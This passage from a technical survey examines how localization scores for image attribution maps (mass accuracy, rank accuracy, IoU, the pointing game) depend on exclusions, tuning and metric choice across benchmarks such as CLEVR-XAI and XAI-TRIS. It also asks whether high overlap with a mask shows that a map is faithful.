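Leaving out all-zero maps, as Arras and colleagues did for Grad-CAM, changes the average. Suppose 10 percent of a study's maps were empty and the rest had a mean mass accuracy of 0.30. The score would be 0.30 if the empty maps were left out, 0.27 if they counted as 0, and 0.286 if they counted as uniform maps and the mask covered 16 percent of each image. The last option seems the fairest, because an empty map carries as much information as a uniform one.

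An evaluation can also drop images by accident. Dividing an all-zero map by its maximum gives 0/0, which most software stores as "not a number". An averaging function that skips such entries then leaves out the image without warning.

Arras and colleagues also removed Integrated Gradients maps whose integral was too imprecise, which completeness makes easy to check. They increased the number of steps from 300 to as many as 30,000 and discarded a map if the relative error was still 0.01 or more, a stricter limit than the 0.05 suggested by the method's inventors. Unlike an empty Grad-CAM map, an imprecise integral is a failure of the calculation rather than the method's definition. But the gradient may change abruptly along the path for the discarded images, and Integrated Gradients might do worse than average on them.

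Other exclusions concern the mask. Chen and colleagues scored only disturbed waveforms, since the others have no disturbance to locate. *Playing the Network Backward* excluded one test image because cropping had removed the whole object. From the complex CLEVR-XAI questions, Arras and colleagues left out existence questions whose answer is no, since no object matches the answer, and questions that involve counting, on which the network was less accurate. These exclusions apply equally to every method, whereas dropping empty or imprecise maps can leave different methods with different images.

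### Choosing the best settings for each method

For each method, Arras and colleagues chose the variant and pooling rule that scored highest on the simple questions, then reported that score. They chose separately for mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Users can't copy this procedure because they normally have no masks to tune with. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and write that an ideal method would have no free parameters.

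A method's settings can change its score a lot. Integrated Gradients has a mass accuracy of 0.71 when its baseline is an image filled with the average colour, but only 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used, which would drop it from third place to ninth of eleven. SmoothGrad and VarGrad would lose at least 0.10 with no more than 100 samples and the stronger noise that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend, leaving them little better than the plain gradient. Guided Backprop scores about 0.10 higher if its rule applies to every ReLU in the network, while Deconvnet scores about 0.15 higher if its rule applies only to the convolutional part.

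Methods with more settings also get more attempts at a high score. SmoothGrad had up to 800 combinations of settings (five noise levels, four sample sizes, four gradient variants and ten pooling rules), while Guided Backprop had 20 and Grad-CAM had three.

The scores are optimistic mainly because they show how each method performs with the right settings, which may be far from its performance with the defaults. This favours methods that are hard to configure. Luck has a smaller effect. With about 39,000 correctly answered questions on 10,000 images, the standard error of a mean score is below 0.004, so picking the best of 800 combinations by chance would add about 0.01 at most.

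Tuning each score separately can also mean that a method's two scores come from different maps. The gradient's mass accuracy of 0.49 comes from squared derivatives and squared lengths, while its rank accuracy of 0.34 comes from ordinary derivatives and the maximum norm. A user who computes only one of these maps may not get both scores.

Arras and colleagues then applied the settings for the simple questions to the complex ones. With the narrowest masks for the complex questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 instead of 0.85, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 instead of 0.71. SmoothGrad fell from 0.60 to 0.49, while Guided Backprop rose from 0.58 to 0.65. These results give some reassurance about the leading methods, but they only partly test the tuning, because the images are the same and many of these masks cover more than one object.

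*Playing the Network Backward* compared 2,021 configurations on 50 validation images, chose one per method by its combined rank on three localization scores, and scored each chosen configuration once on 565 other images. All three localization scores in a row of its results table therefore come from the same configuration. With only 50 validation images, the standard error of a mean share of relevance is about 0.03, so the choice could be a poor one, but that would only lower the test score.

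Even so, tuning raised the share of relevance inside the object from 0.509 to 0.711 for the paper's own method, whose default settings make it equivalent to a standard form of LRP. Tuning also made the maps much less stable. A measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly rose from 0.166 to 0.729. The selected settings carried over to another set of photographs, where the method scored 0.459 without retuning. The best competing method scored 0.413, although it had been tuned on those photographs.

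### The same score, computed differently

By default, Quantus divides a map by its largest absolute value. It has separate options for signs and scaling, and papers use it differently. Nishankar and colleagues converted their maps to absolute values and min-max scaled them before passing them to Quantus. Kim and colleagues write that they normalized their maps and followed the Quantus defaults. Defaults can change between versions, so a reader who wants to repeat their scores needs to know which version they used.

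Settings vary just as much outside Quantus. Lee and colleagues took absolute values, while *READ* counts only positive relevance. Chen and colleagues used min-max scaling only for their figures, but Myana and colleagues used it before thresholding, where it can affect IoU.

You also can't tell from a score's name how it treats negative values. Later definitions of the energy-based pointing game count only positive relevance, but Nishankar and colleagues use the same name for a share of absolute values. For map C with its extra pixel of −3, the first version gives 0.879 and the second gives 0.792.

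Published results for the same network can differ by more than that. Nishankar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both measured the share of relevance inside object outlines for ResNet-50, using photographs from the ImageNet-S collection:

| Method | Nishankar and colleagues, "energy-based pointing game" | Kim and colleagues, "attribution localization" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.370 |
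| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.414 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.424 |

The two studies used different selections of images, so post-processing may not explain the whole gap between their scores. The gap is 0.07 for the gradient and 0.16 for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's lead over the gradient is 0.14 in one study and 0.05 in the other. No single conversion factor would make the two columns agree.

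## How does the choice of metric reorder attribution methods on the same benchmark?

None of the three example maps ranks first on most of the eighteen versions of a localization score tried so far. The table omits the earth mover's score because it depends on the exact positions of the pixels outside the mask. For the two error scores, lower is better.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Map C | Order | Deciding property |
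|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, no margin | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B, then C | peak |
| Pointing game, one-pixel margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | all tied | peak |
| Mass accuracy | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0.879 | C, A, B | mass |
| Rank accuracy | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0.75 | B, C, A | order |
| ROC area | 0.448 | 1.0 | 0.860 | B, C, A | order |
| Average precision | 0.213 | 1.0 | 0.732 | B, C, A | order |
| Size-matched IoU | 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.6 | B, C, A | order |
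| IoU at 0.5 of the maximum | 0.0625 | 0.286 | 0.706 | C, B, A | extent |
| IoU at 0.6 of the maximum | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0.706 | B, C, A | extent |
| IoU at 0.7 of the maximum | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0 | B, A, C | extent |
| IoU averaged over 19 thresholds | 0.0625 | 0.624 | 0.483 | B, C, A | extent |
| Dice at 0.5 of the maximum | 0.118 | 0.444 | 0.828 | C, B, A | extent |
| Pixel accuracy at 0.5 of the maximum | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | C, A, B | extent |
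| Cosine similarity | 0.250 | 0.784 | 0.795 | C, B, A | mass and extent |
| Attention-IoU | 0.241 | 0.804 | 0.883 | C, B, A | mass and extent |
| Mean z-scored relevance | 0.51 | 1.77 | 1.74 | B, C, A | mass and extent |
| Squared error | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.063 | C, B, A | mass and extent |
| Absolute error | 0.152 | 0.200 | 0.091 | C, A, B | mass and extent |

B and C each lead in eight rows, and the two pointing-game rows are ties. The table contains four of the six possible orderings of the three maps. Squaring the maps or raising them to the fourth power before computing mass accuracy produces the other two.

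A scores higher than B on mass accuracy because most of A's total attribution falls on a single mask pixel, while more than half of B's falls outside the mask. B scores higher on rank accuracy because it ranks every mask pixel above every pixel outside the mask.

Methods B and C swap ranks when the IoU threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 of the maximum saliency. The higher threshold shrinks B's region but doesn't change the saliency totals or the order of the pixels.

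C beats A in fifteen rows. It loses only in the pointing game without a margin and in IoU at 0.7, where its stray peak determines the result.

The same properties can reorder methods on a real benchmark, but a reversal may be noise because the scores are averages over many images. The standard error of the mean helps show whether the average order would probably hold on new images of the same kind, while the standard deviation between images helps show whether the difference is large enough to matter for a single map.

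### Mass against rank in CLEVR-XAI

The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order of n methods. If d is the difference between a method's places under the two scores, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, with tied methods given the average of the ranks they span.

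Arras and colleagues scored eleven kinds of saliency map on the simple CLEVR-XAI questions, using two masks and two metrics. The table's last column gives each method's rank under mass accuracy, followed by its rank under rank accuracy, when the mask covers all objects.

| Method | Target object, mass | Target object, rank | All objects, mass | All objects, rank | Places, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
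| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 2 to 2 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 3 to 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1 to 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 4 (tied) to 8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 4 (tied) to 4 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 6 (tied) to 5 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 6 (tied) to 10 |
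| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 8 to 7 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 9 to 9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 10 to 6 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 11 to 11 |

The two metrics rank the methods almost identically when the mask covers only the target object. LRP ranks first on both, the last four places are the same, and the rank correlation is 0.94. When the mask covers all objects, the correlation drops to 0.76. Switching metrics then replaces Integrated Gradients with Excitation Backprop in first place, moves Grad-CAM from tenth to sixth, and lowers SmoothGrad and VarGrad by about four places each.

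The complex questions follow a similar pattern. These are the rank correlations between mass accuracy and rank accuracy for every mask in the benchmark:

| Questions | Mask | Mean mask fraction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Single Object | 0.026 | 0.94 |
| Complex | Unique | 0.051 | 0.96 |
| Complex | Unique First-non-empty | 0.064 | 0.99 |
| Complex | Union | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Complex | All Objects | 0.16 | 0.83 |
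| Simple | All Objects | about 0.16 | 0.76 |

The metrics agree least when the mask covers all objects, regardless of the question. When the mask grows from the target to all objects, the old and new orders of the methods have a correlation of 0.95 under mass accuracy but only 0.79 under rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues write that the order stays largely unchanged, which describes mass accuracy better than rank accuracy.

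#### Why the largest mask changes the order

When the mask includes every object, a map that correctly marks only the target gets a low rank accuracy because it doesn't cover the other objects. Suppose a map evenly marks an average target of 428 pixels and is zero everywhere else, while the mask contains all 2,650 object pixels. Its mass accuracy is 1. Rank accuracy uses the 2,650 top-ranked pixels, which are the 428 target pixels and 2,222 tied zeros. About 14 percent of those zeros fall on other objects by chance, so the expected rank accuracy is only 0.28, lower than Grad-CAM's 0.39.

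Grad-CAM's rise in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that its maps are good. A coarse map that spreads over several objects scores well when the mask includes all of them, whether or not the network used them for this question. Grad-CAM also rises partly because other methods' scores fall. SmoothGrad's rank accuracy drops from 0.49 to 0.34 when the mask grows, even though the chance level rises from 0.026 to about 0.16. Like map A, SmoothGrad's maps may have strong pixels in the right place but little useful order among the rest.

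Arras and colleagues tuned the methods separately for each metric, so the two columns can also differ in which variant of a method they rank. Grad-CAM's tenth and sixth places, for example, come from different layers of the network. For LRP, Excitation Backprop and Integrated Gradients, tuning selected the same variant for both metrics, so only the pooling differs.

#### Are these reversals larger than the variation between images?

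With about 39,000 correctly answered questions, the standard errors are around 0.002 or less. An average difference of 0.02 or more is very unlikely to be chance, so Excitation Backprop does beat Integrated Gradients by rank accuracy on this benchmark.

But its lead is only 0.04, and the standard deviations between images are 0.08 and 0.07, so the ranking is a poor guide to which of the two maps will score higher on a single image. The reversal between Grad-CAM and VarGrad is larger, but mostly in one metric. VarGrad leads by 0.40 in mass accuracy, well above the standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.11. Grad-CAM leads by 0.10 in rank accuracy, where both standard deviations are 0.15.

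No two methods in the table change order with a gap of more than one standard deviation under both metrics. When two methods do change order, one typically leads by a wide margin under one metric and trails slightly under the other.

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy disagree more about the order of methods when scores are summarized by medians instead of means. With all objects as the mask, the correlation between the two orders falls from 0.76 with means to 0.62 with medians, and SmoothGrad is fourth by median mass accuracy but ninth by median rank accuracy. SmoothGrad's mean mass accuracy is 0.73, while its median is 0.81. So the choice of average can change the ranking even when the metric is fixed.

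### Distance against mass in XAI-TRIS

Clark and colleagues present their scores as box plots without a table of values, so exact rank correlations aren't available. The earth mover's score and mass accuracy broadly agree. Under both metrics, no method is best on every problem, three methods based on Shapley values score nearly alike, and the Laplace filter performs strongly on RIGID with smoothed backgrounds.

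Among the top methods, PatternAttribution's standing changes most clearly with the metric. It estimates from the data which part of each neuron's input carries signal, and was meant to avoid crediting suppressors. By mass accuracy, it is the outright best method for the linear classifier and the fully connected network on LIN with white noise, and for the fully connected network on XOR with white noise. By the earth mover's score, it has no such clear lead.

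Clark and colleagues don't explain this difference. The method may put its relevance on the tetrominoes but distribute it unevenly, which doesn't lower mass accuracy. The earth mover's score also depends on how much relevance each shape receives. Suppose a map marks only the T, the mask contains the T and the L, and the two shapes are equally large with centres 45 pixels apart. Half of the relevance must then be moved about 45 pixels, so the score is roughly 1 − 0.5 × 45/89 = 0.75, while the mass accuracy is 1.

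Suppressors also affect some metrics more than others. Smoothing the background lowers most methods' scores, most visibly for RIGID under mass accuracy. This is expected because the earth mover's score penalizes errors close to the tetromino only lightly. A study of suppressors that reported only the earth mover's score could easily miss most of the effect.

The choice of metric also affects comparisons between networks. On RIGID with smoothed backgrounds, the convolutional network's maps score higher than the fully connected network's, and for some methods the gap is wider under mass accuracy.

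The baselines' scores vary much less between RIGID images under mass accuracy than under the earth mover's metric. Uniform noise always has a mass accuracy close to the mask fraction, but its earth mover's score also depends on whether the tetromino is in a corner or near the centre.

Clark and colleagues describe the attribution methods as performing relatively similarly for most combinations of problem and network. When methods' boxes largely overlap, their order means little in practice under either score.

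### Peak against mass on photographs

In the largest of these comparisons, published in August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs. The classifiers were ResNet-50; the vision transformer ViT-B/16; Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, whose attention needs less computation than ViT's; the hybrid MobileViT-v2; and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses a simplified "linear" form of attention.

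The masks in this comparison aren't planted, and the mask changes along with the metric. The pointing game uses the box around the object, while the share of relevance uses the object's silhouette.

Nishankar and colleagues calculated the second score for only six methods: the gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with a more complicated weighting. Each cell below gives the pointing game score, then the share of relevance. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two scores across the six methods.

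| Network | Grad-CAM | VarGrad | SmoothGrad | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.46 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93, 0.56 | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Swin-B | 1.00, 0.51 | 0.71, 0.39 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.93 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84, 0.43 | 0.88, 0.53 | 0.92, 0.43 | 0.74 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.38 | 0.77 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.55 | 0.92, 0.44 | 0.32 |
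| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70, 0.39 | 0.90, 0.54 | 0.92, 0.43 | 0.67 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55, 0.27 | 0.92, 0.57 | 0.92, 0.45 | 0.93 |

Grad-CAM scores 1.00 on both Swin-B and MaxViT-S in the pointing game, which uses boxes, but 0.51 and 0.60 when scored by the share of relevance inside the object's silhouette. Much of this drop could come from the change of mask alone. The boxes cover 59 percent of the image on average and the silhouettes 18 percent, so a map that filled the box evenly would never miss in the pointing game but would have only about 30 percent of its relevance on the object.

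#### Grad-CAM's lead survives better than it seems

Switching from the box-based pointing game to share of relevance does not reverse the order of Grad-CAM and VarGrad on any of the eight networks. VarGrad ties or beats Grad-CAM on five networks by share of relevance, and it already did so on four of them in the pointing game. On the fifth, MobileViT-v2, VarGrad trails by 0.10 in the pointing game and ties by share of relevance. Nishankar and colleagues nonetheless conclude from these five networks that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artifact of the pointing game.

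Averaging each method's place over the eight networks gives a similar picture:

| Method | Mean place, pointing game | Mean place, share of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| VarGrad | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gradient | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Gradient×Input | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Changing the score and mask shows that Grad-CAM's maps put much less of their relevance on the object than a perfect pointing game score might suggest. But Grad-CAM is second among the six methods in both columns, so the change doesn't show that the pointing game ranked it too high.

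#### A peak in the wrong place

Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 shows the largest reversal in the benchmark. It ranks last of the six methods in the pointing game with 0.49, which is below chance, but second by share of relevance with 0.44. The plain gradient scores 0.65 in the pointing game and 0.30 by share of relevance.

Nishankar and colleagues don't report standard deviations for these scores, but a score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the standard error of a mean over 1,000 images is at most about 0.016. If the errors of two methods are independent, the standard error of their difference is at most about 0.022. Grad-CAM++ scores 0.16 lower than the gradient in the pointing game and 0.14 higher in the share of relevance, so both differences are far larger than sampling error.

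Grad-CAM++ divides by a sum of higher derivatives that can come close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens more often when every part of the image can influence every other part, as in ViT-B/16. In a separate test, they slightly perturbed 100 images and measured how much each map changed. On this network, the median change for Grad-CAM++ was 2.0 but the mean was 18.1, because the maps for a few images changed far more than the rest. This instability could plausibly misplace the peak while leaving a fair amount of relevance on the object, as in map C.

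The change of mask can't explain why the peaks were wrong, because the silhouette lies inside the box and a peak that misses the box also misses the silhouette. The change may still have contributed to the new order, since the other methods would also lose some hits with the smaller target.

Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 has a similar problem. It ranks last under both scores, but its pointing game score of 0.55 is slightly below chance, while its share of 0.27 is above the chance level of 0.18.

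Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between the two scores averages 0.71. Changing the network reorders the methods more. Nishankar and colleagues compared the pointing game rankings for every pair of networks and found a mean correlation of 0.35, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The two averages cover different numbers of methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, someone choosing a method for a transformer should probably worry more about whether a ranking came from ResNet-50 than about which localization score was used.

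### Two reversals that may be noise

Smaller studies can exaggerate the effect of the choice of metric. Karimzadeh and colleagues scored their outline method and four others by rank accuracy and mass accuracy on 100 COCO and 100 ImageNet photographs. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and DINO, a transformer trained without labels.

| Photographs | Network | Outline method's place by rank accuracy | Place by mass accuracy | Rank correlation, five methods |
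|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ResNet-50 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| COCO | DINO | 3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4 | 2 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet | DINO | 4 | 1 | 0.36 |

On ImageNet with DINO, the outline method has a mass accuracy of 0.814 (95 percent interval 0.745 to 0.883), and Integrated Gradients has 0.637 (0.573 to 0.701). The intervals don't overlap, so the outline method's lead is probably real.

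Integrated Gradients has the higher rank accuracy, 0.610 to 0.601, but each interval extends about 0.06 in both directions, so the difference could easily be chance. This suggests that only mass accuracy separates the two methods, rather than that each metric has a different winner. The same applies to COCO with DINO. Two methods have slightly higher rank accuracy there than the outline method, so the paper's statement that the outline method consistently has the best rank accuracy on COCO is too strong.

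Myana and colleagues' method, ERIG, leads the next-best method by an average of only 0.44 percent on three scores computed by revealing or removing pixels in the map's order, but by about 24 percent on localization. They point out that noise doesn't change order-based scores if it leaves the ranking intact. However, the first three scores measure the network's reaction, while localization measures overlap with an object, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring the map's values instead of its order.

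#### Top-k intersection and rank accuracy on satellite images

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) compared top-k intersection with rank accuracy on three collections of satellite images. The classifiers recognize types of land, such as forest or farmland. The mask for each type is the area that type covers on a land-cover map, so these masks aren't planted either. The study tested five attribution methods and a map of random numbers on 1,024 images per collection.

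Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and one might expect them to agree closely. On two collections they mostly do, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.87. On the third, BigEarthNet, the correlation is −0.69:

| Method | Top-k intersection | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| LRP | 0.48 | 0.45 |
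| Random map | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM moves from first to last of the five methods. But the scores in the first column span only 0.02, less than the largest possible standard error of a difference with this many images. DeepLIFT's 0.05 lead over Grad-CAM in the second column is more likely to be real. The strong negative correlation mostly comes from ranking methods that top-k intersection can't distinguish.

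With so few methods, the correlation is also imprecise. The correlation between two random orders of five methods averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the eleven methods in CLEVR-XAI, the standard deviation would be 0.32.

The random map's expected score on each image is the mask fraction under both metrics, for any k, so its two averages should be nearly the same. They are 0.47 and 0.42 on BigEarthNet, and 0.59 and 0.37 on the DeepGlobe collection. The 0.22 gap on DeepGlobe is far too large to be chance. The two columns must differ in something besides the formulas, perhaps the averaging, the software or a later rescaling. Until someone finds the cause, these results can't show how much of the reordering comes from the metrics themselves.

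Large land areas also reduce the differences between methods. Klotz and colleagues note that when one land type fills the image, every map gets a perfect top-k intersection. The same is true of rank accuracy. Such images add 1 to every method's total, which leaves fewer images that can distinguish the methods.

### Which methods move the most?

Methods that produce maps with extreme shapes change position the most. For the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, LRP stays first or second under both metrics and both masks, and Deconvnet stays at or near the bottom. Grad-CAM's smooth, coarse maps can help its rank accuracy when the mask is large, but its position also depends on object size. The outline method of Karimzadeh and colleagues does better under mass accuracy, probably because it marks almost nothing outside one region.

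SmoothGrad and VarGrad start from the same noisy copies of the image, but their ranking depends on the metric. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, SmoothGrad beats VarGrad in the pointing game on six of eight networks and ties on one. VarGrad wins on seven networks and ties on the other when the metric is share of relevance.

On most of the networks where the order reverses, at least one of the two differences is too small to be conclusive. The reversal is clearest on PVT-v2, where SmoothGrad leads by 0.04 in the pointing game, about three standard errors if the errors are independent, and VarGrad leads by 0.10 in share of relevance. The consistent direction across networks adds some support, although all eight networks were given the same photographs.

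The likely reason is that VarGrad computes a variance, which averages squared deviations, while SmoothGrad averages the gradients without squaring them. VarGrad's maps are much more concentrated. On a scale where 0 means an even map and values near 1 mean that a few pixels hold nearly all the relevance, VarGrad scores between 0.58 and 0.78 across the networks, and SmoothGrad between 0.27 and 0.41. Like squaring a finished map, this concentration raises the share of relevance inside the object if the strongest pixels are mostly there.

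CLEVR-XAI offers a rough check, because Arras and colleagues also tried SmoothGrad with squared gradients and used that version for mass accuracy. VarGrad's advantage disappears there, with SmoothGrad scoring 0.60 and VarGrad 0.58 on the target object, and 0.73 and 0.72 on all objects. The network and images are different, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that VarGrad's lead on photographs may come more from squaring than from locating the evidence more accurately.

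## Does a higher score mean a more correct map?

The formulas for localization scores contain only the map and the mask, so a map that copies the mask scores 1 whatever the model uses. People still often read these scores as measures of correctness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), for example, lists the pointing game and IoU among the measures of fidelity.

### Faithful maps that lose points

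Suppose a faithful map gives the same score to every pixel that the model uses and 0 to all others. In the example image, it would get these scores against the planted 4 by 4 square, with ties averaged for rank accuracy:

| What the model uses | Pixels used | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the square | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a quarter of the square | 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
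| the square and a one-pixel margin | 36 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| the square and a second one elsewhere | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A faithful map does not lose mass accuracy when the model uses only part of the mask, but it scores lower on all three metrics when the model also uses pixels outside the mask. In the last two rows, maps A and C have mass accuracies of 0.833 and 0.879, both higher than the faithful map's.

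The scores differ again if the model relies on the two squares unequally. If the planted square should receive 60 percent of the relevance, the faithful map has a mass accuracy of 0.6 and a rank accuracy of 1. If it should receive 40 percent, these drop to 0.4 and 0. IoU at half the maximum is 0.5 in both cases.

The second source of evidence may lie outside the image. *GRAIL* (2026) includes a test on 40 heart recordings (ECGs), where the expected region is an annotated spike in the heartbeat. When the patient's age was held fixed, the method picked out the expected region in 57.5 percent of recordings. When the method could also assign relevance to age, this fell to 32.5 percent, while the paper's measure of faithfulness hardly changed. The paper treats the drop as a finding about what matters for the prediction, which seems right. The recordings are annotated time series, not images with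 planted ground truth, but the same could happen with any model that has a second input.

#### When the benchmark excludes pixels on purpose

Suppressor pixels are a deliberate case of a second region. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example with two inputs. The first contains the signal plus noise, s + d, and the second contains only the noise, d. A model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second from the first:

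$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

The gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. If the mask contains only the first input, the gradient's mass accuracy is 0.5 when computed from absolute values, even though the output is equally sensitive to both inputs.

Gjølbye and colleagues want explanations to mark only features statistically related to the class. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a simple linear approximation of the model near the image, such as the one LIME computes. It then uses training data to measure how strongly each input varies with that approximation's output. In the two-input example, the noise doesn't vary with s, so the second input gets no relevance and the mass accuracy rises to 1. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS.

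Whether its maps are more correct depends on what they are meant to show. They are better at showing which pixels carry information about the class, but the gradient in this example is better at showing which pixels would change the output if altered. The XAI-TRIS masks mark the pixels that carry information about the class, so a higher score is evidence only that a map shows those pixels better.

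### How benchmarks adjust their masks

Adding a contour to the mask, like the 3-pixel one in XAI-Units, can change the score a lot. Suppose a network recognizes the square in the example image by its outline, using the 12 border pixels and the 20 pixels just outside them. A faithful map has a mass accuracy of 12/32 = 0.375 if the mask covers only the square, but 1 if the mask includes a one-pixel contour.

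The contour has to be thin compared with the image, though. If a 4 by 4 square sits in the middle of a 10 by 10 image, adding 3 pixels on each side would cover the whole image, and every map would score 1. Lee and colleagues let users set the width.

CLEVR-XAI's masks leave out shadows, but this can't change the best methods' scores much. Only 4 percent of LRP's relevance and 3 percent of Integrated Gradients' fell on the background, so even if all of it were on shadows and correct, their scores could rise by at most that much. The gradient's score is less certain because 34 percent of its relevance fell on the background.

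The union masks in the LIN and MULT problems of XAI-TRIS can cover twice as many pixels as a network needs. A network could solve LIN by detecting only whether the T is present. A faithful map would then mark half of the mask and get a mass accuracy of 1, a rank accuracy of about 0.53 and an IoU of 0.5. The union mask is therefore reasonable for mass accuracy, but it makes the other two scores hard to interpret.

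All of these masks stay the same when the model changes. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues that a good metric should not always give the best score to the same explanation when the model changes. A fixed mask violates this principle unless the experimenter has made sure that every model under test uses the same pixels.

One way to be sure which pixels a model uses is to build the model as well as the images. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) does this with convolutional networks and vision transformers whose pixel contributions are known exactly. It describes the ground truths in many earlier studies as guessed. It also finds that attribution methods highlight every instance of a concept even when only some contribute to the output. If the mask covers all instances, this mistake would raise the score.

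### Two heart models with similar overlap

Han and Kim tested in July 2026 whether overlap with an annotated region indicates how much a model depends on that region. They used two models, a video transformer called VideoMAE and a convolutional network called R(2+1)D, to estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The masks are experts' tracings of the ventricle, converted to a 7 by 7 grid.

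The overlap score is the fraction of the thresholded map that lies inside the ventricle. Han and Kim divided it by the score of random maps that went through the same procedure. They then measured dependence separately, in three steps:

1. They filled the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture, in all 32 frames, and recorded how much the prediction changed.
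2. They did the same to a control region of equal area.
3. They replaced the region that the map itself had selected, leaving out any part inside the ventricle, in case the model was using something that the tracing omits.

| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
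| Cases where neither region moves the prediction | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Area under the curve | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On adults, the models' overlap scores differ by 18 percent, but their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. The fourth row is the most worrying because when VideoMAE's prediction responded to neither region, its maps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, nearly as much as usual.

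The area under the curve in the last row is the probability that a case with high dependence on the ventricle has a higher overlap than a case with low dependence. For VideoMAE, this probability is close to 0.5, which is chance level.

The dependence measurements appear reliable, since two independent batches of replacements agreed with a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98. But the result depends on which frames the researchers alter. When they replaced the ventricle only in the two annotated frames, VideoMAE's prediction changed no more than when they replaced the control region, because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle.

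#### How much the comparison proves

Han and Kim conclude that overlap orders the models correctly but understates the gap between them. The order is correct for the two models on adults, but not across all three columns. R(2+1)D has higher overlap on children than on adults, although replacing the ventricle has a smaller relative effect on children.

The contrast between 18 percent and a factor of three also comes partly from the scales of the two measures. Overlap can't exceed 1, and the measured chance level for adults was 0.164, so the ratio of overlap to chance can't exceed about 6.1. The dependence ratio has no such limit. The maps also came from different attribution methods, Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and a method based on attention and gradients for VideoMAE, so differences in overlap can't be attributed to the models alone.

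The areas under the curve avoid the scale problem because they depend only on the order of cases within one model. They are the best evidence in the study that high overlap on an image is a weak indicator of whether the model used the region in that image.

#### What carries over to planted masks

Scores on planted masks also compare a map with a mask without checking the model, so the same basic argument applies to them. Han and Kim mention the pointing game as an example. The problem is probably smaller with planted masks, because a network with 99 percent accuracy on the *Where's Waldo?* pages can use only the shapes, whereas a heart model may get its information from tissue around the ventricle.

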